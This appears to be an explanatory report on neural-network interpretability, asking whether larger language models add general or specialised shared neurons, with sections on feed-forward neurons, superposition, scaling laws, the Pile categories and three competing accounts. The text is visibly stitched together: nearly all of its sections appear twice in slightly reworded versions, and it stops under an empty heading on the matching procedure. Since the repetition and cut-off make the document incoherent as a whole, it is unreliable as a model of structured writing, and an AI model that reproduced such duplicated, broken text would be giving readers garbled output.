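# Do larger models add general or specialised shared neurons?

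## The question and the competing accounts

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training gradually adjusts until the program does its task well. The network contains many small units called neurons, each of which produces a number in response to the input text or image. Two networks that start from different random parameters mostly use their neurons differently, as might be expected, but some neurons match. For example, networks from two different teams may each contain a neuron that gives high values on French text and low values on everything else. These are called shared neurons, and larger networks contain more of them than smaller ones.

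What the additional shared neurons in larger models respond to is a separate and less settled question. They could respond to features found in almost any text, such as plural nouns, or to features that matter in only one kind of text, such as the syntax of a programming language. They could also be narrower versions of neurons that smaller models already had. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question most directly. The preprint covers language and image models over a wide range of sizes and argues that the shared neurons of larger models are more specialised.

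### Neurons in a feed-forward layer

The language models discussed here are transformers, which process text as tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward layer, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), the feed-forward layers hold roughly two thirds of the parameters and are mainly responsible for detecting properties of the text.

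Write $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the vector that the feed-forward layer of block $\ell$ receives at token position $t$. The layer computes

$$m_t^{(\ell)} = \phi\left(W_{\text{in}}^{(\ell)} h_t^{(\ell)} + b_{\text{in}}^{(\ell)}\right)$$

and then passes on $W_{\text{out}}^{(\ell)} m_t^{(\ell)} + b_{\text{out}}^{(\ell)}$ to the rest of the model. Training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The function $\phi$ is fixed, and the layer applies it to every entry of the vector separately. In the Pythia models, which come up below, $\phi$ is a function called GeLU: it lets large positive numbers through almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into something close to zero. Each entry of $m_t^{(\ell)}$ is one neuron, and the value of that entry on a given token is the neuron's activation there.

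A neuron therefore has an input side, a row of $W_{\text{in}}$ that determines which vectors activate it, and an output side, a column of $W_{\text{out}}$ that determines what it contributes when active. This contribution often makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. For example, a neuron for French text would have an input row whose product is large with the vectors of French tokens and small or negative with those of other tokens.

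The reason to study single entries of the vector, rather than mixtures of them, is that $\phi$ acts on each entry separately, so rotating the vector before $\phi$ changes what the layer computes. The vector $h_t$ has no such preferred axes, since the operations around it are linear and a rotation in one place can undo a rotation in another. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes it plausible, but doesn't guarantee, that a single neuron stands for something.

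### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as the text being French, a token being a closing bracket, or a number being a count of people. The field has no agreed definition. Gurnee and colleagues require that most humans would recognise the property, while *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) treats a feature as a direction in the space of activations, whether or not anyone has a word for it. The difference seldom matters here, except that the number of features counted in a model depends on the definition used.

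A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The line between monosemantic and polysemantic neurons depends on how finely one divides concepts. A neuron that responds to cats and dogs looks monosemantic if one thinks in terms of mammals, but polysemantic if one thinks in terms of species. Dravid and colleagues, who give this example, therefore avoid a fixed definition and look only at trends. It is also hard to prove that a neuron is monosemantic. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a neuron that seems to detect only French might also respond to something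 too rare to show up in an ordinary sample of text.

The usual explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping sets of neurons. This works because most features are absent most of the time. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer of a Pythia model that all respond to the phrase "social security", which means something different from its two words apart. Each neuron also responds to many unrelated phrases, so a high activation on any one of them is only weak evidence of "social security". But the unrelated phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations identifies "social security" almost perfectly. Superposition also causes interference, because when one of these neurons is active for some other reason, the rest of the model receives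 a weak false signal of "social security".

To recover features from such mixtures, researchers train a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on a layer of 512 neurons. A dictionary entry is not a neuron of the model, so evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

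Superposition complicates the question because a model can represent a feature without giving it a neuron of its own. If a larger model has a shared neuron for JavaScript and a smaller model has none, the smaller model may still represent JavaScript across a dozen neurons that each do other things too. An added shared neuron means that a feature has come to have its own neuron in more than one model. The feature may be new to the larger model, or the smaller model may already have represented it across several neurons.

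A general feature is useful across many kinds of input; parts of speech are the standard example. A specialised feature, such as JavaScript syntax, is useful mainly within one domain. Many features fall in between. For example, "this text is code" applies to many programming languages but not to novels or court rulings. Specialisation differs from selectivity, which concerns how few things a neuron responds to. A neuron that responds only to question marks is highly selective but not specialised.

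A shared neuron is one whose activations match those of a neuron in an independently trained model when both models process the same text. Dravid and colleagues call these Rosetta Neurons and pair two neurons when each is the other's closest match by correlation. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses "universal neurons" for much the same thing.

### What counts as a larger model

Size can mean the number of parameters or the number of neurons, and the two grow at different rates. From the smallest Pythia model to the 6.9-billion-parameter version, parameters grow roughly a hundredfold, from 70 million, while neurons grow a little over fortyfold, from about 12,000 to about 524,000. Parameters grow faster because larger models also use longer vectors, and every neuron needs one input weight and one output weight for each entry of the vector. Dravid and colleagues measure size in neurons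 when they ask how fast the shared population grows, which is the natural choice because they sample neurons.

Size is rarely the only thing that changes. Developers tend to give larger models more text as well, and then a specialised neuron in the larger model could owe its existence to the extra neurons or to the extra reading. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, separate the two with a standard formula for a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token:

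$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training data and $L_0$ is the error that no model can remove; researchers fit the other constants to experiments. More data shrinks the last term but not the middle one. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of advantage that a large model can have over a small one. An advantage is learnable via data scaling if the small model would match the large one given unlimited data, and learnable via model scaling if it would still fall short.

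Pythia models of every size are trained on the same mixture of text and the same number of tokens, which rules out the explanation that a larger model has more neurons for code because it was trained on more code. A smaller model might still lack a JavaScript neuron because it doesn't have the capacity for one. Or it might have the capacity but learn more slowly from the same text, in which case longer training would eventually have produced the neuron.

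### The model families and the Pile

The measurements on language models come mainly from four families, each offering the same basic design in several sizes. EleutherAI's Pythia is the most useful because its developers built it for comparisons across size. The others are GPT-2 (2019), OPT (Open Pre-trained Transformer, 2022) and Qwen2.5 (2024). Dravid and colleagues use six sizes of Pythia (160 million to 12 billion parameters), seven of OPT (125 million to 30 billion), three of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion) and five of Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion to 32 billion). They use only models that have finished their basic training on text prediction and have had no further training.

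Shared neurons are identified by pairing models of about the same size from different families, such as Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B. This is a stricter test than comparing two training runs of one model, because the families differ in architecture and training text. But a neuron counts as shared only if both models have formed it, so if one model was trained on little text from some domain, the pairing can miss the other model's neurons for that domain. GPT-2 was trained on little code, so pairing it with Pythia could miss code neurons that pairing Pythia with OPT would find.

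The Pile is a public collection of English-heavy text from 22 sources, about 800 gigabytes in size. The Pythia models were trained on it, and Dravid and colleagues run about 10 million tokens of it through each pair of language models to see which neurons respond alike. To study domains, they sort the 22 sources into five categories. The table shows shares of tokens in their validation sample.

| Category | Share of tokens | Sources include |
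|---|---|---|
| Code | 11.95% | GitHub |
| Mathematics | 3.17% | DM Mathematics |
| Formal and scientific | 46.44% | ArXiv, PubMed, FreeLaw, patent backgrounds, StackExchange |
| General prose | 34.30% | Web pages, Wikipedia, books, European Parliament proceedings |
| Conversational | 4.15% | Film subtitles, chat logs, Hacker News, the Enron emails |

The categories are based on a document's source, not its content, so they are only a rough guide to domain. A StackExchange question that is mostly Python counts as formal and scientific text, as does an ArXiv paper full of equations. The "mathematics" category contains a single source. The categories are also broad, so a neuron for Python and a neuron for all programming languages both count as "code", which matters for telling the accounts apart.

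### The claim and its two readings

In the preprint's discussion of specialisation, Dravid and colleagues write that "larger models do not just add shared neurons for basic features" but extend the shared population towards more specialised domains. The word "just" implies that larger models add both general and specialised shared neurons.

On the weak reading, larger models add shared neurons for specialised features as well as general ones, while on the strong reading they add them for specialised features instead of general ones. The sentence implies only the weak reading, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for the strong one.

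Let $G$ be the number of shared neurons for general features in a model and $S$ the number for specialised features. The weak claim is that $S$ is higher in a large model than in a small one. The strong claim is that $S$ is higher but $G$ is not. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the small model has 100 shared neurons, 80 general and 20 specialised, and the large model has 200, 140 general and 60 specialised. The weak claim is true, and the specialised share has risen from 20% to 30%. But 60 of the large model's 100 additional shared neurons are general, so the strong claim is false, and so is the milder claim that most of the additional neurons are specialised.

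A rising specialised share establishes the weak claim as long as the total number of shared neurons is growing, but no change in proportions, however steady, can establish the strong claim. Testing the strong claim requires a count of the general neurons at each model size or, better, a list of them.

A feature can also be general without being basic. Basic features, such as punctuation or capital letters, are simple and tend to be general. But "this sentence contradicts the one before it" is a more difficult feature that would be useful in law, fiction, code comments and chat. Even if larger models stopped adding neurons for basic features, they might still be adding them for difficult general features like this one.

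### The three accounts

On the general-features account, the shared neurons that larger models add mainly encode general features. No one is known to defend this account outright, and it serves mostly as a contrast to the other two. The closest papers address different questions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that larger LLaMA-3 models devote more of their capacity to abstract conceptual structure, but it studies the geometry of concepts, not neurons. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) is about neurons shared between languages within one model, and it compares older and newer generations of models rather than smaller and larger ones.

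There is still a case for the view that larger models add general shared neurons. A general feature is useful on a large share of all tokens, so even a modest improvement in how cleanly a model represents it might justify another neuron. The method of finding shared neurons also favours general features. Two model families trained on different text are most likely to share neurons for what their texts have in common, which is grammar, punctuation and common sense more than any single programming language. The natural reply is that general features are so useful that small models already have neurons for them, and a larger model has to add something else. Much of the disagreement is about how soon models run out of general features that lack a neuron. That should happen early if those features are things like parts of speech, but they might last through many doublings in size if they include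 things like contradiction.

On the rarer-features account, larger models keep the shared features of smaller ones and add rarer, more specialised ones. This account has the most developed theory. As Gurnee and colleagues summarise it, the quantization hypothesis of Michaud and colleagues (2023) is that features have a natural order, set by how much each reduces the loss, and that larger models learn features further down the list. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model, in which a feature's utility is the product of how often its task comes up and how much the feature contributes to that task. They show that a model of width $N$ keeps exactly the $N$ features with the highest utility. Neither work addresses shared neurons, but Dravid and colleagues extend the idea to them. They argue that as models grow, features from further down the list become clean enough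 to have their own neurons, and that these are the neurons that recur across models.

The theories rank features by importance or utility, but the conclusion is about specialisation, which is a different property. A rare feature can be general, such as a semicolon before "however", which is uncommon but turns up in every kind of formal writing. "This text is code" is a specialised feature, yet it applies to nearly 12% of the tokens in the sample from the Pile. The rarer-features account therefore leads to specialisation only if the features further down the list belong mostly to narrow domains. Dravid and colleagues reason that they do, because rarer patterns lie deeper in the list. This is a reasonable guess about language, but it doesn't follow from the theory.

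According to the splitting account, larger models replace a neuron for a broad feature with several neurons for narrower cases of that feature. Elhage and colleagues gave the earliest known description of this happening between small and large language models. They noticed several cases in which a neuron in a small model seemed to turn into a group of neurons in a larger one. For example, a neuron for hexadecimal numbers seemed to split into neurons for particular hexadecimal characters. They said they had not investigated the pattern in detail. A year later, Gurnee and colleagues described splitting as a second process that runs at the same time as the one in the quantization hypothesis, and illustrated it with a hypothetical example about text in all capitals.

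A precise definition comes from work on sparse autoencoders. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats a unit $\theta$ as the set of inputs that it responds to, and says that $\theta$ has split into $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_r$ when

$$\theta \approx \bigcup_{j=1}^{r} \theta_j \quad \text{with} \quad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \ \text{ for } j \neq l$$

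When a unit splits, the narrower units together cover what the broad one covered, and hardly any input activates two of them. This definition also applies to neurons, but the evidence from sparse autoencoders does not, because their features split when a researcher enlarges the dictionary, even if the underlying model is unchanged. Bricken and colleagues describe this kind of splitting, using one model and increasingly large dictionaries.

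The formula also doesn't specify whether the larger model keeps the broad neuron. The splitting account says that narrower neurons replace it. If the larger model instead keeps the broad neuron and adds narrower ones, the result is hard to distinguish from the rarer-features account, in which a neuron for code would stay while a neuron for JavaScript appeared. Both accounts predict new, narrower neurons, so they differ in whether the broad one remains.

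### One example on all three accounts

A small model might have three shared neurons: one for capital letters, one for code and one for the end of a sentence. The neurons for capital letters and sentence endings are general, while the one for code is specific to a domain. A model with four times as many neurons might have six shared ones. Every account is consistent with that number, so we can't tell from the count alone which account is right.

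If the general-features account is right, the larger model still has neurons for capital letters, code and the end of a sentence, and the three new ones are for, say, plural nouns, negation and numbers that state a quantity. All three new neurons would be active in a novel, a patent and a chat log. The share of shared neurons specific to one domain would fall from one in three to one in six.

If the rarer-features account is right, the larger model again has the three old neurons. It also has new ones for JavaScript syntax, equations in scientific papers and citations of court cases, so four of its six shared neurons are now specific to a domain. The code neuron and the JavaScript neuron are both active on a JavaScript file, but only the code neuron is active on a Python file.

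If the splitting account is right, the larger model has two narrower neurons in place of each neuron in the small model. The neuron for capital letters splits into one for capitals that begin a name and one for capitals that begin a sentence. The code neuron splits into one for Python and one for JavaScript, and the end-of-sentence neuron into one for full stops and one for question marks. Two of these six neurons are specific to a domain, the same proportion as in the small model.

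That last figure depends on how the splits fall, and I chose them to fall evenly.

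## The question and the competing accounts

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training gradually adjusts until the program does its task well. The network contains many units called neurons, each of which produces a number in response to the input text or image. When two networks start from different random parameters, most of their neurons don't match, and there is no obvious reason they should, but some do. For example, two networks trained by different teams may each contain a neuron that gives high values on French text and low values on everything else. Matching neurons like these are called shared neurons, and larger networks contain more of them than smaller ones.

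What the additional shared neurons in larger models respond to is less settled. They could respond to features found in almost any text, such as plural nouns, or to features that matter in only one kind of text, such as the syntax of a programming language. They could also be narrower versions of neurons that smaller models already had. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question most directly. The preprint covers language and image models over a wide range of sizes and argues that the shared neurons of larger models are more specialised.

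### Neurons in a feed-forward layer

The language models in this report are transformers, which process text in pieces called tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward layer, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. The model picks out properties of the text mainly in the feed-forward layers, which hold roughly two thirds of its parameters, according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023).

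Write $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the vector that the feed-forward layer of block $\ell$ receives at token position $t$. The layer computes

$$m_t^{(\ell)} = \phi\left(W_{\text{in}}^{(\ell)} h_t^{(\ell)} + b_{\text{in}}^{(\ell)}\right)$$

and then passes on $W_{\text{out}}^{(\ell)} m_t^{(\ell)} + b_{\text{out}}^{(\ell)}$ to the rest of the model. Training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The function $\phi$ stays fixed, and the layer applies it to every entry of the vector separately. A common choice is a function called GeLU, which lets large positive numbers through almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into something close to zero. Each entry of $m_t^{(\ell)}$ is one neuron, and the value of that entry on a given token is the neuron's activation there.

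Each neuron has a row of $W_{\text{in}}$, which determines which vectors activate it, and a column of $W_{\text{out}}$, which determines what it contributes when active. This contribution often makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. For example, a neuron for French text would have an input row that gives a large product with the vectors of French tokens and a small or negative product with the rest.

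The reason to look at single entries of the vector, rather than divide it some other way, is that $\phi$ acts on each entry separately. Replacing the entries with mixtures of themselves, by rotating the vector before $\phi$, therefore changes what the layer computes. Many other vectors in the model have no such preferred axes, since the operations around them are linear and a rotation in one place can undo a rotation in another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, call a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes it plausible that a single neuron stands for something, but does not guarantee it.

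### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, for example that the text is French, that a token is a closing bracket, or that a number counts people. The field has no agreed definition. Gurnee and colleagues require that most humans would recognise the property, while *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) treats a feature as a direction in the space of activations, whether or not anyone has a word for it. The difference seldom matters here, but the number of features counted in a model depends on the definition used.

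A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. For example, one polysemantic neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The line between monosemantic and polysemantic neurons is blurry because it depends on how finely one divides concepts. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cats and dogs, which looks monosemantic if the concept is mammals but polysemantic if each species is a separate concept. For this reason, they avoid a fixed definition and look only at trends. It is also hard to prove that a neuron is monosemantic. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a neuron that seems to detect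 only French might also respond to something too rare to appear in an ordinary sample of text.

The usual explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping sets of neurons. This works because most features are absent most of the time. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer of a language model that all respond to the phrase "social security", which means something different from its two words apart. Each neuron also responds to many unrelated phrases, so a high activation on any one of them is only weak evidence of the phrase. But the unrelated phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations identifies "social security" almost perfectly. The drawback is interference. When one of these neurons is active for some other reason, the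 rest of the model also receives a weak false signal of "social security".

To recover features from such mixtures, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on a layer of 512 neurons. A dictionary entry is not a neuron of the model, so evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

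Because of superposition, a model can represent a feature without having a neuron dedicated to it. If a larger model contains a shared neuron for JavaScript and a smaller model doesn't, the smaller model may still represent JavaScript well, using a dozen neurons that each do other things too. A shared neuron is added when a feature comes to have its own neuron in more than one model. That feature may be new to the larger model, or the smaller model may already have represented it across several neurons.

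A general feature is useful across many kinds of input; parts of speech are the standard example. A specialised feature, such as one for JavaScript syntax, is useful mainly within one domain. Many features fall in between. For example, "this text is code" applies to many programming languages but doesn't help with novels or court rulings. Specialisation is distinct from selectivity, which is how few distinct things a neuron responds to. A neuron that responds only to question marks is highly selective but not at all specialised, because question marks appear in many kinds of text.

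A shared neuron is one whose activations match those of a neuron in an independently trained model when both models read the same text. Dravid and colleagues call these Rosetta Neurons and pair two neurons when each is the other's closest match by correlation. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses the term "universal neurons" for much the same thing.

### What counts as a larger model

Size can mean the number of parameters or the number of neurons, and the two grow at different rates. In the Pythia family of language models, the model with 70 million parameters has about 12,000 neurons and the one with 6.9 billion has about 524,000, so parameters grow roughly a hundredfold while neurons grow a little over fortyfold. Parameters grow faster because larger models also use longer vectors, and each neuron needs one input weight and one output weight for every entry of the vector. Dravid and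 colleagues measure size in neurons when they study how fast the shared population grows, which is the natural choice because they sample from the neurons.

Size is rarely the only thing that changes. Developers tend to give larger models more text as well, and then a specialised neuron in the larger model could owe its existence to the extra neurons or to the extra reading. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, separate the two with a standard formula for a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token:

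$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the amount of training data and $L_0$ the error that no model can remove; researchers fit the other constants to experiments. More data shrinks the last term but not the middle one. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of advantage a large model can have over a small one. The advantage is learnable via data scaling if the small model would catch up given unlimited data, and learnable via model scaling if it would still fall short.

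Pythia models of every size learn from the same mixture of text and the same number of tokens, so if a larger model has more neurons for code, the reason isn't that it has read more code. At least two other explanations remain possible. A smaller model might lack a JavaScript neuron because it doesn't have the capacity for one. Or it might have enough capacity but learn more slowly from the same text, in which case longer training would eventually have produced the neuron.

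### The model families and the Pile

The measurements on language models come mainly from four model families: Pythia, GPT-2 (2019), OPT (Open Pre-trained Transformer, 2022) and Qwen2.5 (2024). Pythia is the most useful because the research organisation EleutherAI built it for comparing models of different sizes. Dravid and colleagues use six sizes of Pythia from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, seven of OPT from 125 million to 30 billion, three of GPT-2 from 124 million to 1.5 billion, and five of Qwen2.5 from 1.5 billion to 32 billion. They include only models that have finished their basic training on text prediction and had no further training.

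To find shared neurons, they pair models of about the same size from different families, for example Pythia-1.4B with OPT-1.3B. This is a stricter test than comparing two training runs of one model, because the families differ in architecture and training text. But a neuron counts as shared only if both models have formed it, so if one family was trained on little text from some domain, the comparison will miss that domain's neurons in the other model. GPT-2 was trained on little code, so pairing it with Pythia could miss code neurons that another pairing would find.

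The Pile is a collection of about 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources. The Pythia models were trained on it, and Dravid and colleagues run about 10 million tokens of it through each pair of language models to find neurons that respond similarly. To study domains, they sort the 22 sources into five categories. The table shows shares of tokens in their validation sample.

| Category | Share of tokens | Sources include |
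|---|---|---|
| Code | 11.95% | GitHub |
| Mathematics | 3.17% | DM Mathematics |
| Formal and scientific | 46.44% | ArXiv, PubMed, FreeLaw, patent backgrounds, StackExchange |
| General prose | 34.30% | Web pages, Wikipedia, books, European Parliament proceedings |
| Conversational | 4.15% | Film subtitles, chat logs, Hacker News, the Enron emails |

The categories are based on a document's source rather than its content, so they are only a rough guide to domain. A StackExchange question that is mostly Python counts as formal and scientific text, as does an ArXiv paper full of equations. "Mathematics" refers to a single source. The categories are also broad, so a neuron for Python and a neuron for all programming languages both count as "code".

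### The claim and its two readings

The claim at issue comes from the preprint's discussion of specialisation, where Dravid and colleagues write that "larger models do not just add shared neurons for basic features" but extend the shared population towards more specialised domains. The word "just" implies that larger models add shared neurons of both kinds.

The sentence could mean that larger models add shared neurons for specialised features as well as general ones (the weak reading), or instead of general ones (the strong reading). It implies only the weak reading, but a hurried reader will easily take it to mean the strong one.

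The weak claim is that a larger model has more shared neurons for specialised features than a smaller one. The strong claim is that it has more of these but no more shared neurons for general features. In an invented example, a small model has 100 shared neurons, 80 general and 20 specialised, and a large model has 200, 140 general and 60 specialised. The weak claim is true here, and the specialised share rises from 20% to 30%. The strong claim is false, because the large model also has 60 more general neurons. Those 60 are a majority of the 100 added neurons, so the milder claim that most of the added neurons are specialised is false too.

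If the total is growing, a rising specialised share establishes the weak claim, but no change in proportions, however steady, can establish the strong one. Testing the strong claim requires a count of the general neurons at each model size or, better, a list of them.

The word "basic" can also be confused with "general". Basic features, in the ordinary sense, are simple ones such as punctuation or capital letters. These tend to be general, but general features can be complex. A feature that detects when a sentence contradicts the one before it is not simple, but it is general, because it would be useful in law, fiction, code comments and chat. Even if larger models stopped adding neurons for basic features, they might still add neurons for general features like this one.

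### The three accounts

According to the general-features account, the shared neurons that larger models add mainly encode general features. This account has no known outright defender and serves mostly as a contrast to the other two. The closest papers address different questions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that larger LLaMA-3 models give more of their capacity to abstract conceptual structure, but it studies the geometry of concepts, not shared neurons. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) studies neurons shared between languages within one model, and it compares older and newer generations of models rather than models of different sizes.

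Still, larger models might add general shared neurons, because a general feature is useful on a large part of all tokens, and even a modest improvement in how cleanly a model represents it might justify another neuron. The method of finding shared neurons also favours general ones. Two families that learned from different text are most likely to agree about what their training texts have in common, which is grammar and punctuation more than any single programming language. The natural reply is that general features are so useful that small models already have neurons for them, so a larger model's extra neurons have to go to something else. Much of the disagreement is about how soon models run out of general features that lack a neuron. This should happen early if those features are things like parts of speech, but they might last through a great many doublings in size if they include things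 like contradiction.

The rarer-features account is that larger models keep the shared features of smaller ones and add rarer, more specialised ones. It has the most developed theory. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization hypothesis in 2023. As Gurnee and colleagues summarise it, features have a natural order based on how much each reduces the loss, and larger models get further down the list. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model in which each feature has a utility, the product of how often its task comes up and how much the feature contributes to that task. The best model of width $N$ keeps exactly the $N$ features with the highest utility. Neither paper is about shared neurons, but Dravid and colleagues argue that as models grow, features from further down the list become clean enough to have their own neurons, and that such neurons are the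 ones that recur from model to model.

The theories rank features by importance or utility, but the conclusion is about specialisation, which is a different property. A semicolon before "however" is uncommon but appears in every kind of formal writing, while "this text is code" is a specialised feature that applies to nearly 12% of the tokens in the sample from the Pile. The rarer-features account therefore leads to specialisation only if the features further down the list belong mostly to narrow domains. Dravid and colleagues assume something like this when they reason from rare patterns to specialised domains. This is a reasonable guess about language, but it doesn't follow from the ranking alone.

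On the splitting account, larger models replace a broad feature's neuron with several neurons for narrower cases of it. Elhage and colleagues gave the earliest known description of this happening between small and large language models. In several cases, a neuron in a small model seemed to turn into a group of neurons in a larger one. For example, a neuron for hexadecimal numbers gave way to neurons for particular hexadecimal characters. They said they had not investigated the pattern in detail. A year later, Gurnee and colleagues described splitting as a second process that runs at the same time as the one in the quantization hypothesis, and gave a hypothetical example about text in all capitals.

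A precise definition comes from work on sparse autoencoders. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats a broad unit $\theta$ as having split into narrower units $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_r$ when

$$\theta \approx \bigcup_{j=1}^{r} \theta_j \quad \text{with} \quad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \ \text{ for } j \neq l$$

The narrower units together cover what the broad one covered, and hardly any input activates two of them. This definition also applies to neurons, but the evidence doesn't carry over, because a sparse autoencoder splits features when a researcher enlarges its dictionary, even if the underlying model doesn't change. Bricken and colleagues describe this kind of splitting, using one model and increasingly large dictionaries.

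The formula also leaves open what happens to the broad neuron. The splitting and rarer-features accounts both predict new narrow neurons, but under the splitting account these replace the broad one. If the larger model keeps the broad neuron and adds narrower ones, the result is hard to distinguish from the rarer-features account, under which a neuron for code would also remain when a neuron for JavaScript appeared.

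### One example on all three accounts

Suppose a small model has only three shared neurons: one for capital letters, one for code and one for the end of a sentence. Only the code neuron is specific to a domain. Now suppose a model with four times as many neurons has six shared ones. That count is consistent with every account, so it can't show by itself which account is correct.

If the general-features account is right, the larger model still has neurons for capital letters, code and the end of a sentence, and the three new ones are for, say, plural nouns, negation and numbers that state a quantity. All three new neurons would be active in a novel, a patent and a chat log. The proportion of shared neurons specific to one domain would fall from one in three to one in six.

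Suppose instead that the rarer-features account is right. The three old neurons remain, but the three new ones are for JavaScript syntax, equations in scientific papers and citations of court cases. Four of the six shared neurons are now specific to a domain. The code neuron and the JavaScript neuron are both active on a JavaScript file, but only the code neuron is active on a Python file.

On the splitting account, the larger model replaces each of the small model's neurons with two more specific ones. Instead of one neuron for capital letters, it has one for capitals that begin a name and one for capitals that begin a sentence. Instead of one for code, it has one for Python and one for JavaScript, and instead of one for the end of a sentence, it has one for full stops and one for question marks. Two of these six neurons, those for Python and JavaScript, belong to a domain, which is the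 same proportion as in the small model.

That last figure depends on how the neurons happen to split. If the neuron for capital letters had split by subject, into one for statute titles and one for constants in computer programs, four in six neurons would be specific to a domain, the same proportion as under the rarer-features account.

### What each account predicts

| What one measures as models grow | General-features account | Rarer-features account | Splitting account |
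|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron for a fixed broad feature, such as the end of a sentence | Stays, and neurons for other broad features join it | Stays, and neurons for rarer features join it | Goes, and several narrower neurons divide its inputs between them |
| The mix of domains among shared neurons | Moves towards the proportions of the text itself | Moves towards narrow domains such as code and mathematics | Moves towards narrow domains only if broad features split along the lines of domains |
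| A small model's neuron, when one looks for it in a larger model | One close counterpart | One close counterpart | No close counterpart, but partial matches with several neurons |

The mix of domains is the easiest of these to measure, and it separates the general-features account from the rarer-features account, but it is a poor guide to splitting. With categories as broad as the five above, if a neuron for code is replaced by one for Python and one for JavaScript, the count for "code" rises from one to two, but the totals don't show whether the original neuron survived. Checking that requires following a particular broad feature across model sizes.

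Following a neuron from a small model into a larger one sounds simple, and the splitting account even gives a figure to look for. Suppose that the small model's neuron is either on or off, that it is on for a fraction $p$ of all tokens, and that in the larger model $r$ neurons divide those tokens equally, with no two on at once. The correlation between the old neuron and any one of its successors is then

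$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{r-p}}$$

which is close to $1/\sqrt{r}$ when $p$ is small. For a neuron that is on for 4% of tokens, a split in two gives a correlation of 0.70 and a split in four gives 0.49. An intact neuron would give something nearer to 1.

In real networks, the correlation can drop just as far without a split if the small model's neuron is somewhat polysemantic and its counterpart in the larger model is clean. Adding up the activations of the supposed successors helps, since after a true split the sum should reproduce the old neuron's activation. But the sum can also reproduce it when the feature is in superposition, as the three neurons for "social security" show. Gurnee and colleagues suggest distinguishing splitting from superposition by checking which neurons are active together. After a split, only one of the successors responds to any given case, whereas in superposition all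 of them respond at once.

Pairing neurons by closest match would not distinguish a neuron that splits in the larger model from one that survives. After a split, the old neuron and one of its successors will usually be each other's closest match, so the old neuron would be counted as a survivor. The analysis therefore has to consider the strength of the match as well. Dravid and colleagues avoid this problem in their main counts because they pair models of about equal size, but for the same reason those counts do not trace what happens to any particular neuron as models grow.

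## Counting the neurons that different models share

The claim that larger models contain more shared neurons depends on how those neurons are counted, and the method behind the main results comes from work on images. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues compared eight vision models, some of which generate pictures while others classify or encode them. They generated 1,600 pictures with one model, ran them through another, and looked for neurons in the two models that were active in the same parts of the pictures. They typically found around 50 concepts this way, such as a person's head, a hand or the outline of an object.

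The 2023 paper also gives an example of how correlation can mislead. Two matched neurons were active on dogs' tongues, but also on the spot where a tongue would normally be in a picture of a dog whose tongue wasn't visible. The neurons do match, but "tongue" is not quite the right label for them.

### The matching procedure

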